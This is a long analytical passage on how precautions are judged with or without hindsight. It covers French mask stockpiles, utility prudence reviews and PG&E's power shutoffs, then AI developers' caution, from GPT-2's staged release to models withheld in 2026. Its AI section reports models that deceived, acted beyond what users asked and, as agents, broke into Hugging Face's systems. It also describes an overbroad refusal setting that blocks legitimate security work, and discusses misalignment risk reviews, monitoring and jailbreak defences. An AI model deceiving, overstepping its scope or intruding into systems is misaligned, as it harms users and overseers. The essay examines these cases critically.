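Many of the witnesses who blamed the outcry had reasons to prefer that explanation. It vindicates Bachelot and Houssin, whose purchases the critics had attacked, and gives Buzyn a reason for not knowing about the stock. Delon's secretariat had written the ambiguous guidance of 2013, and Bertrand's office had approved the pause in buying respirators. Ciotti belonged to the party that had governed in 2009. The witnesses may still be right, and Delon and Bertrand had seen the pressure on ministers firsthand.

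Ciotti also proposed that parliament debate the size and condition of the stockpile every year as part of the social security budget. Parliament considers that budget in the autumn, so a debate in 2018 could have revealed the loss of 613 million masks more than a year before Covid-19 reached France.

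## How utility regulators treat spending that turned out not to be needed

French officials could only guess how parliament and the press would treat a surplus of masks. American electricity companies have more guidance, because the commissions that set their prices have formal rules for spending that proved unnecessary. Depending on the rule, a commission judges either the decision to spend or the result. Its choice of rule can determine whether customers or shareholders pay for an abandoned power station.

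### How a utility recovers its costs

Most electricity companies are local monopolies, so a state commission limits what they may charge. It works out how much money a company needs to collect each year:

revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + rate of return × rate base.

The rate base is what investors have spent on power stations, lines and other assets, minus the depreciation already charged. The rate of return covers interest on the company's debts and a profit for its shareholders. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion plant that should last 40 years, and the commission allows a 10% return. In the first year customers pay $100 million in return and $25 million in depreciation, on top of the plant's running costs. If the commission excludes the plant when it sets rates, customers pay neither amount and the investors bear the loss.

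### The prudence review

In a prudence review, a regulator judges whether a company's spending was reasonable given what the company knew, or could have known, when it made the decision. Regulators seldom used these reviews until the 1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than companies had forecast and the cost of nuclear plants rose sharply. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns, Poling and colleagues, 1985), a study for state regulators, counted 42 state cases that made significant use of the idea between 1974 and 1983, compared with nine in the previous 30 years.

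A review that follows their guidelines goes through these steps:

1. The commission presumes that the company's decisions were prudent.
2. A challenger, often the commission's own staff, presents evidence that creates serious doubt about a particular decision.
3. The company then has to prove that the decision was reasonable in the circumstances.
4. The commission reconstructs those circumstances from facts about the time of the decision, without using hindsight.
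5. If the decision was imprudent, the commission estimates what it cost and makes the shareholders pay that amount.

A bad result, such as a large, unexplained cost overrun, can justify opening an investigation at the second step, but it can't count toward the verdict at the fourth.

Michigan's review of the Enrico Fermi-2 nuclear plant shows how much work such a review takes. The commission's staff first asked whether the state had needed the plant, and then compared its cost with that of similar plants. They would have stopped there if the cost had been near or below average. It was higher, so they sent more than 440 requests for information, interviewed managers and foremen, and tried to work out which delays had held up the whole project. They counted a decision as prudent if the company had analysed it properly, even when unforeseen events later proved it wrong. They recommended that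 shareholders bear $365 million of the $3.1 billion cost. About a third of the $365 million was for avoidable delays.

Courts can enforce the ban on hindsight. In Florida, a hook broke at a nuclear plant and dropped a 2,000-pound test weight onto fuel assemblies. The state commission found the company imprudent for not checking the hook, but the Florida Supreme Court overturned the finding because the commission had relied on hindsight. Even so, a ban may not change how commissioners think. In Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, a judge's warning about hindsight made almost no difference to the verdicts.

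The prudence test is also vague. Commissions have rejected a standard as lenient as the business judgement rule, which protects company directors from personal liability, and instead ask what a reasonable person would do. Power Magazine asks how that standard applies to a billion-dollar choice among nuclear power, clean coal, new transmission lines and paying customers to use less electricity. Courts have sometimes defined prudence as avoiding "unreasonable costs", which does not clarify the test.

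Several commissions also apply the prudence test to decisions made during construction. A company that was prudent to start a plant can then be judged imprudent for finishing it, if it should have noticed that customers no longer needed the power. The German auditors held the health ministry to the same standard when they looked for a fresh justification for each large mask contract.

### The used-and-useful test

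Under the used-and-useful test, regulators consider whether an asset is serving customers now. In Michigan's simple version, a plant passes if it is in service. Under stricter versions, customers must also need the plant's output, so a commission can exclude part of a working plant as excess capacity. A cancelled plant fails every version, even if the original decision to build it was sensible.

The used-and-useful test is sometimes more lenient than a prudence review. A plant that cost twice as much as it should have can pass the test as soon as it produces electricity, whereas a prudence review may exclude much of the extra cost. Companies therefore tended to invoke prudence to defend cancelled plants, while their opponents invoked it against overpriced ones. Burns and colleagues found that most commissions let companies recover most or all of what they had spent on cancelled plants. But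 few commissions relied on prudence alone, and most also referred to the used-and-useful test or to a general balance between the interests of customers and investors.

### One cancelled project under both rules

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Company v. Barasch* (1989) concerned spending that passed the first test but failed the second. In 1967 Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania electricity company, joined four others in a plan to build seven large nuclear units. The companies cancelled four of the units in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on those four.

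The state commission found that the companies had been reasonable and prudent at every stage. It concluded that the 1967 forecasts had pointed to growing demand and cheap nuclear power, that nobody could have predicted the events that proved them wrong, and that the companies had stopped work at the right time. In January 1983 the commission let Duquesne recover the money from customers over ten years, at about $3.5 million a year.

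But about a month earlier, Pennsylvania had enacted Act 335, which barred electricity companies from charging customers for a new facility until it was "used and useful in service to the public". The commission thought the law only kept the cancelled plants out of the rate base and still allowed the ten yearly payments. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed and ruled out any recovery.

Even the commission's original order made investors share the loss, because Pennsylvania did not let companies earn a return on the cost of cancelled plants while they waited to recover it. At the 11.64% overall return that the commission allowed Duquesne, ten yearly payments of $3.47 million, or $34.7 million in total, were worth only about $20 million at the start.

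| Rule | What customers pay | Value lost by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery of prudent spending | $34.7 million plus a return on the unpaid balance | Nothing |
| The commission's order of 1983 | $34.7 million over ten years, with no return | About $15 million |
| Act 335 | Nothing | $34.7 million |

Duquesne and a smaller partner, Pennsylvania Power, argued that the law took their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Constitution protects a company from prices that are unfairly low overall but does not require any particular method of setting them. The cancelled plants equalled about 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base, and losing the payments would reduce its yearly revenue by 0.4%. The commission could lawfully have produced the same revenue by approving the payments and allowing a slightly lower rate of return.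 Nobody had shown that the reduced prices endangered the company's finances or underpaid its shareholders for their risk.

The companies' stronger argument was that the law was inconsistent. Under an older method, regulators valued a company's assets at their current worth. Investors lost money on bad projects but could earn more than the cost of good ones, much as in a competitive market. Pennsylvania instead allowed a standard return on the original cost. Adding a used-and-useful test to that system makes investors bear the losses from failed projects without the extra profit from successful ones.

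The Court answered that a higher rate of return can make up for the extra risk. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript of the oral argument, a justice asks whether the company would be harmed at all if the state raised its return from 18% to 25% in exchange. But the Court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods, so that investors paid for bad projects at some times and lost the benefit of good ones at others. Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, added that a court might have to count all prudent investment when deciding whether a company's overall return was fair.

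In October 1985, before the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Pennsylvania's legislature once again allowed the commission to let utilities recover prudent spending on cancelled plants. The change came too late to help Duquesne.

Duquesne's spending was on capacity to meet expected demand and had little to do with safety, but the same legal principle applies to a regulated company's safety spending. A state may make investors pay for a reasonable decision that turned out badly, as long as their overall return remains fair. A precaution can pass the used-and-useful test even if the danger never arrives. A flood wall around a power station is in service whether or not the river ever rises, so it resembles a working plant more than a cancelled one. Act 335 also made an exception for necessary safety improvements at existing plants. The precautions most at risk of being excluded from customers'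 rates under such a test are those that a company abandons halfway, or spare capacity that a commission considers excessive.

### Whether hindsight makes companies invest less

Burns and colleagues warned that if commissions regularly disallowed large costs, companies might invest as little as possible, borrow at higher rates and avoid new technology. The economist Thomas Lyon later worked out when to expect these effects.

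Suppose a company can buy the power its customers need for 100 million, or build a new kind of plant that is equally likely to cost 60 million or 120 million. Building is the better choice because it costs 90 million on average. However, the commission reviews the spending afterwards and lets the company recover no more than the 100 million it would have spent on buying the power. If the plant costs 60 million, the company recovers all of it. If the plant costs 120 million, the company loses 20 million. Building therefore loses the company 10 million on average, so it will buy the power instead.

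Lyon (1995), in *Regulatory Hindsight Review and Innovation by Electric Utilities*, finds that the threat of a review can push a company from a risky new technology that is cheaper on average to a conventional one that costs more. He also finds that well-designed profit sharing can solve the problem. In the example, the company would break even on average if it could keep half of any saving, because it would gain 20 million when the plant was cheap and lose 20 million when it was expensive. Customers would still pay only 90 million on average.

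But hindsight can also improve decisions. If the plant would cost 80 million or 140 million, it is a bad project, yet a company that earns a return on whatever it spends might build it anyway. A review that limits reimbursement to 100 million removes that incentive. Lyon (1991), in *Regulation with 20-20 Hindsight*, finds that reviews based on avoided costs need not cause underinvestment. In one of his models, they reduce the company's tendency to build risky projects that are too large. In another, the commission may have to raise the allowed return so that the company doesn't expect a loss. With that adjustment, the review leaves the level of investment unchanged and stops the company from paying too much for certainty about construction costs.

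These results depend on the commission being able to find out what electricity from another source would have cost. Regulators of precautions usually lack a comparable figure, because after a quiet year they cannot observe the cost of a disaster that the precaution may have prevented. In the earlier cost-test example, a regulator who paid only when the precaution prevented a loss would have to identify those 4 cases in 100 and pay 250 million for each to cover the cost of all 100. Reviewing the decision rather than the outcome is therefore more necessary for precautions than for power plants.

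Commissions also have to decide which companies to review. *Toward a Benchmark for Optimal Prudency Policy* (Encinosa and Sappington, 1995) models a regulator who chooses when to hold a prudence review and what should follow from it. In the model, the best policy is to review a company after particularly bad performance, which is consistent with the practice of letting a bad result overcome the presumption of prudence. Companies that the regulator rated well beforehand should face less risk and smaller expected penalties. The best policy also generally includes rewards, whereas the reviews that Burns and colleagues describe could at most let a company keep its normal return. A company that expects penalties but no rewards has good reason to avoid projects that might attract a review.

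Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, used companies' investment after the large disallowances of the 1980s to test whether regulators had been opportunistic, meaning that they waited until a company had sunk its money into a plant and then refused to let it recover the cost. Opportunism should make every company under the same commission wary of investing, because any of them could be next, while penalties for bad management should deter only badly managed companies. Lyon and Mayo therefore compared investment by all the companies in a jurisdiction, including those that had lost nothing, and found little evidence of opportunism.

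This is reassuring about the regulators' motives, and it makes it less likely that fear of them would cause a general collapse in investment. It is weaker evidence about spending on precautions. Companies have a legal duty to supply their customers, so they can't stop building because they distrust the commission. Some may also have expected harsh treatment before the first disallowance, and if so, their behaviour would not have changed much afterwards. The disallowed costs also came mostly from power stations, and a company can postpone optional safety work with much less risk of anyone noticing than if it postponed a power station.

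### California's power shutoffs

Power lines can start wildfires when strong winds bring them down or blow branches onto them. To prevent this, California's electricity companies sometimes cut the power in dangerous weather, which blacks out everyone on the line whether or not a fire would have started. On 9 October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties. Two more shutoffs followed that month, and at one point about 975,000 accounts had no power. Many customers had no power for nearly a week.

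A shutoff costs the company much less than it costs its customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutoff removes a 1% chance of a $10 billion fire but costs the public $200 million in spoiled food, closed businesses and medical emergencies. The expected saving is only $100 million, so the shutoff does more harm than good. But a company that would have to pay for the fire, and loses only $10 million in electricity sales, will order it anyway. PG&E had gone bankrupt in January 2019 because of claims from earlier fires, so it had a strong reason to be cautious even when its customers bore most of the cost.

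The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), could have examined whether each shutoff was necessary. But according to RCRC, an association of rural counties, CPUC staff did not evaluate in their first report on the 2019 shutoffs whether the decisions to cut power were reasonable, because that would have needed a far more extensive inquiry. Line inspections would have provided some evidence for such an inquiry. Companies inspect their lines before turning the power back on, and a branch lying across a wire suggests that the line might have started a fire if it had been live.

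The commission instead penalised PG&E for how it had carried out the shutoffs. In the CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), an administrative law judge found that the company's website was down or unusable for most of the first shutoff, although its notices had sent customers there. The maps were inaccurate, and emergency services could not get into the portals where PG&E was supposed to share data with them. About 50,000 customers received no advance notice, including roughly 1,100 whom PG&E had registered as depending on electricity for medical reasons.

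PG&E argued that it had made reasonable efforts and had failed to notify only about 3% of affected customers. The judge replied that 50,000 customers was still a substantial number, and that PG&E could have notified many of them by preparing better and working with local authorities. This reasoning would have been just as sound if every shutoff had proved necessary.

To set the penalty, the judge considered how severe the violations were, how the company had behaved, what it could afford, the public interest and earlier decisions. San José said it had spent more than $1 million responding to the shutoffs. The parties also described an industrial customer that had not received proper notice and shut down its plant at its own expense to avoid an accident. The judge set the penalty at $106 million, to deter future violations and hold PG&E to account, but subtracted $86 million that the company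 had already credited to customers' bills. The remaining $20 million went to further bill credits and a backup battery programme. The CPUC's *Disposition Letter for PG&E AL 6399-E* records that the full commission approved the same net amount in September 2021.

The gross penalty was close to what PG&E later accepted in a settlement with CPUC over the Kincade fire. That fire started in PG&E's territory in the same month, burned more than 77,000 acres and destroyed about 374 buildings. Under the settlement, shareholders paid a $40 million penalty and lost the right to recover $85 million from customers. Although the regulator's penalties for a botched shutoff and a large wildfire were similar, the incentive to cut power remained strong because a company responsible for a fire also has to compensate the victims, which can cost billions.

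A separate decision in June 2021 came closer to judging whether the shutoffs were justified. CPUC (2021) found that PG&E and California's two other large electricity companies had not reasonably considered the dangers shutoffs create for the public. They had treated C in the cost test as close to zero. The commission ordered them to give up the revenue from electricity they could not sell during future shutoffs until they could show that they had improved at identifying and weighing public harm. This made shutoffs more expensive for the companies by the same amount whether or not they were necessary. Later that month, in new rules, CPUC (2021) described shutoffs as a last resort that companies must use consistently with their legal duty to protect the public.

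### Safety certificates and the test of prudence

Before 2019, a California utility that wanted its customers to pay for wildfire damage had to prove that it had acted prudently. Under Assembly Bill 1054, passed in July 2019, the commission must presume that a company with a valid safety certificate acted reasonably, unless another party raises serious doubt, which the company must then dispel. Burns and colleagues recommended the same sequence in 1985, but without requiring the company to earn the presumption in advance. The requirements for a certificate include an approved wildfire prevention plan, a safety committee on the company's board and executive pay linked to safety. The law also set up a fund to help pay wildfire claims, and it limits how much a certified company must repay the fund if the commission finds it imprudent.

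In the blame model, the certificate lowers d, the penalty for a disaster that happens despite precautions. This gives companies a reason to prepare, but if the state does not examine their plans carefully, it could also reward them for preparations that do little to reduce the risk. The certificate does not protect a company that cuts power when no fire follows, so it did not reduce PG&E's penalties for its shutoffs.

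Recent shutoffs show that companies still face both kinds of risk. On the evening of 6 January 2025, just before the windstorm that spread deadly fires around Los Angeles, Southern California Edison was considering cutting power to more than 400,000 customers, about an eighth of the total, according to a California State Assembly paper. In May 2026, PG&E cut off only 4,583 customers across 15 counties (PG&E 2026), compared with 975,000 in October 2019. Different weather may explain much of that gap, but a company that can disconnect a few thousand customers at a time does far less harm when no fire comes.

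Burying power lines would make many shutoffs unnecessary, but it is very expensive. According to Energy Central (2025), the commission tightened its rules for these projects in December 2025. A project now qualifies only if its expected benefits at least equal its costs and it meets set risk thresholds. To recover the money, the company must also show that burying the line is better than the alternatives. The commission weighs costs against expected benefits before the company spends anything, so burying a line through a forest that never burns could still count as justified. The commission will have to check the risk estimates closely, because a company earns a return on every line it buries and so profits from overstating the danger.

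## How precautions by AI developers have been judged

Companies that develop AI have mostly chosen their own precautions. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have judged those precautions without any agreed test, whereas a Californian utility can look up the test that its commission will apply to a new safety project. The longest-running argument has been about GPT-2, which the San Francisco developer OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019.

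### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can then write text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but also withheld the training data and training code.

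The company was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Larger versions have more parameters, the values adjusted during training.

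| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the first version, but much less than the full model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse |

Outside partners tested the model in the meantime. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers at Cornell University found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

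When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, its reasoning was similar to the cost test. Readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Since the smaller version was already public, releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same research found that GPT-2's text was hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of it. But suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website came from GPT-2. It would flag 95 of those and 495 posts by people, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human writing. A careful propagandist could have used GPT-2 all year without anyone proving it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

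### Criticism before and after the result

Many researchers objected to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 within days, before there was any result to judge. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language largely thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, disagreed that the model was nothing special but had another objection. He estimated that training a copy would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government trying to swing an election could easily afford but hobbyists and small organisations could not.

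This objection lowers p − q in the cost test, the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk, because withholding the model would mostly stop the people least able to do large-scale harm. Howard expected withholding it to allow at least a couple of months of preparation, which he thought worthwhile, but also to leave the public with weaker defences. He ended by admitting he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

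The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full model, but criticised how it had reached and presented the decision. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before giving researchers a chance to study it, and had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. EFF also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

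These objections would have been just as strong if GPT-2 propaganda had spread widely that spring. By August, critics could add that copies of the model existed. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had made one. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying. This argument was based partly on results, but it doesn't depend on hindsight because OpenAI and Howard had both predicted the copies in February.

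In a popular criticism, people who think AI warnings are exaggerated cite GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to release and then released without disaster. But OpenAI had warned about spam and disinformation and had never predicted a catastrophe, so the absence of one doesn't show whether its forecast was right.

Supporters mostly valued OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model as practice. The Stanford student Eric Zelikman argued in The Gradient (*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*) that OpenAI was right, even though he expected copies within a few months. He wanted researchers to work out their rules on a model that wouldn't "break the internet" before they faced a more dangerous one. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to start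 setting them.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists several groups that followed OpenAI's example and held back their own large models, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, who had independently replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, decided not to, in order to support responsible publication norms. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also adopted a staged release, approved of the intention but doubted that it needed "all the fanfare".

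Huyen's verdict seems about right. The delay probably did little to protect against GPT-2, and OpenAI could have known this from what it would cost to copy the model. As a trial, the delay required little sacrifice, though Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and supported the decision, was sad about the applications that hobbyists and start-ups could no longer build. Practice can be valuable even when the feared harm doesn't appear, but almost any precaution could be excused as practice, so there should be some evidence that people learned from it. Other groups copied the approach, which is modest evidence that they did.

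OpenAI later cited the GPT-2 rollout in explaining its approach to safety. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher there who had worked on both the original announcement and the May update, publicly criticised the company's account of the rollout, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. A developer's statements from the time are better evidence about a precaution than its later descriptions.

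### Safeguards before proof that they were needed

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution and said that they might prove unnecessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection both for a model that crosses a danger threshold and for one that the company cannot yet show to be safely below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

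Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The previous model was far enough below the threshold not to need them. The new one did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It also wanted to get the safeguards working before it needed them and to start finding their faults.

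The safeguards had two parts:

- Other AI models, called classifiers, read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", methods of phrasing requests that reliably defeat the protections.
- More than 100 security controls made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it slow to copy such a large file.

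Anthropic said the classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing and would sometimes block legitimate questions, but it gave no figures for either. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

This decision is better documented than the one on GPT-2, because it has a threshold, test results, a list of costs and a condition for stopping. An outsider still can't complete the cost test, since C is described only as "moderate" and Anthropic gave no estimate of p or q. Anthropic also withheld details of the attacks it feared most, so as not to encourage them. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

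*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of doing too little and weakening its earlier promises. A reader asked in reply whether the word "precautionary" meant that Anthropic had technically kept its promise. Voluntary caution has a weakness here, because a company that applies a safeguard without conceding that its rules require it gets credit for being careful and can still drop the safeguard.

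### Models that developers held back in 2026

The main cases of 2026 involved models that could attack computer systems or that disobeyed instructions. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to a group of technology companies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this step unusual. Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Under Project Glasswing, these companies would first use the model to strengthen their code.

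Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The release does not by itself show that the April alarm was needless, because a head start for defenders is supposed to end. EFF's old objection to the disclosure analogy counts in Anthropic's favour here, since software companies, unlike readers of fake news, can repair a flaw once they know about it. To judge the restriction, a reviewer would need to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed in those two months and how many remained in June.

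OpenAI faced a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it planned to release that reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy (Fortune, 2026). The company limited the release. OpenAI reported that, in its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. For accounts it considered risky, OpenAI set the model to refuse a wider range of requests, including some with legitimate uses. This precaution can also block the work of security engineers whom the system misjudges, and OpenAI's refusal rate doesn't measure that harm.

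Later that month OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back with them. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), so the problem was closely related to the model's main selling point.

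Experts judged the halt the next day, before any outcome could influence them. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, published several in its *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would want a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called it a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

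None of these three experts thought OpenAI had been too careful. Its reasons for the cancellation were also stronger than its reasons in 2019, because it had seen the behaviour in its own tests, while in 2019 it had worried about what strangers might do. But the experts approved of OpenAI's conclusion without having seen the evidence for it. Baronchelli said the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and Barez noted that OpenAI had not explained exactly what it meant by staying "in scope".

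OpenAI also had a recent safety failure. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the blame model, an incident like this raises m, the blame for a disaster that follows too little precaution. The incident makes the cancellation easier to explain, whether or not OpenAI would have cancelled a year earlier.

The Hugging Face breach also shows that withholding a model from sale does not prevent the harm it can do inside the company. According to Fortune, one of the models that played a key part was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged this limit when she said that development should be safe both inside the company and after release. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubted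 whether their companies could ever safely release their strongest models, and that some staff were discussing keeping such models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### A correct conclusion with an inadequate argument

Outsiders can judge a precaution more thoroughly when the developer writes down its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded from a chain of claims that the risk was low. These include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

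Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the chapter in October for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

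METR asked whether the argument for low risk depended on the model's limited capability or on the developer's safeguards. A reviewer who looked only at results would have had nothing to criticise, since no catastrophe had occurred. The distinction matters because a limit on capability disappears as models improve, and a company that had wrongly credited its safeguards would be badly unprepared when it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and, independently, a 20% chance of being misaligned in a way that the safeguards would miss. The risk is 1%. If the next model is certainly capable enough and the safeguards are no better, the risk rises to 20%.

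Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than a state auditor.

METR had much more access to private data for its second review, which covered the chapter on AI systems that automate AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if a company recognises it before any harm occurs, so the lack of harm would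 not excuse Anthropic if it missed the warning.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture and some actions taken at substantial cost, but still thought the culture was inadequate.

### Whether AI safety advocates have cried wolf

The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem" among AI safety advocates, in which people discount their warnings because companies keep releasing new systems without the catastrophe they warned of. Others add that people once feared trains and electricity too.

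The charge is strongest against anyone who predicted a particular disaster by a particular date, but critics rarely cite such a prediction. A request on Twitter for specific forecasts that had failed produced none that clearly qualified, although fewer than 10,000 people saw it and many of them probably sympathised with the advocates. Some famous warnings are too recent to have failed. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected systems smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so the public cannot judge that forecast wrong before 2043.

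Critics have a better case against some proposed rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, suggested strict requirements for models trained with 10²³ or more arithmetic operations. It thought such models could threaten human survival if seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that level and was freely available. Proposing a safeguard is different from predicting a disaster without it. But the threshold was a poor choice on the evidence of the time because harmless models had already crossed it, and critics can say so without waiting to see whether such models cause harm.

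The main defence of repeated warnings is that a missed threat can do far more harm than a false alarm. If losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as answering a false alarm, a village should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf that the lookout helps to drive away. In the cost test, with L equal to 100 × C, a warning that would prevent the whole loss is worth heeding whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. A lookout who gets only one chance to shout will wait until the wolf is obvious, which may be too late. Fear of ridicule can also silence people in AI, just as f, the blame for needless caution, deterred the official in the blame model.

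The arithmetic of false alarms assumes that villagers keep responding and that every alarm imposes the same burden. Evidence from tornado and hurricane warnings suggests that false alarms sometimes weaken the response to the next one, though less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. If only half the village responds to the hundredth alarm, the first 99 did more harm than wasting the villagers' time. AI precautions also differ greatly in the burden they impose. Delaying a chatbot for a few months is a small burden compared with halting a whole industry, and a warning that justifies the delay may not justify the halt.

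Forecasters can excuse any number of alarms by saying "I only said it was possible." Stated probabilities make that excuse easier to test. If a forecaster accurately gives a 5% chance of disaster on each of ten separate occasions, there is about a 60% chance that no disaster happens, so a quiet record is little reason to doubt the forecaster. If the forecaster says 50% each time, the chance of ten quiet outcomes is about 0.1%, and listeners should stop trusting the figures after such a record. Without numbers, the two forecasters sound much the same, and critics can treat both as if they had promised a disaster.

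Baronchelli cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to stop regarding the danger from groups of AI agents as purely theoretical. The attack was far less severe than the catastrophe some advocates fear, so it doesn't prove that they are right to fear one, but it is evidence against treating every earlier warning about uncontrolled agents as a false alarm.

### The suspicion that warnings are advertising

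People have a further reason to doubt a developer's warnings about its own product, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is impressive. Researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity this way in 2019, and Anthropic has since given sceptics similar grounds for suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that the company released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. By itself, that timing is weak evidence for either of two opposite suspicions, that the April warning had advertised the model to investors or that the company had abandoned its caution too soon because it needed to impress them.

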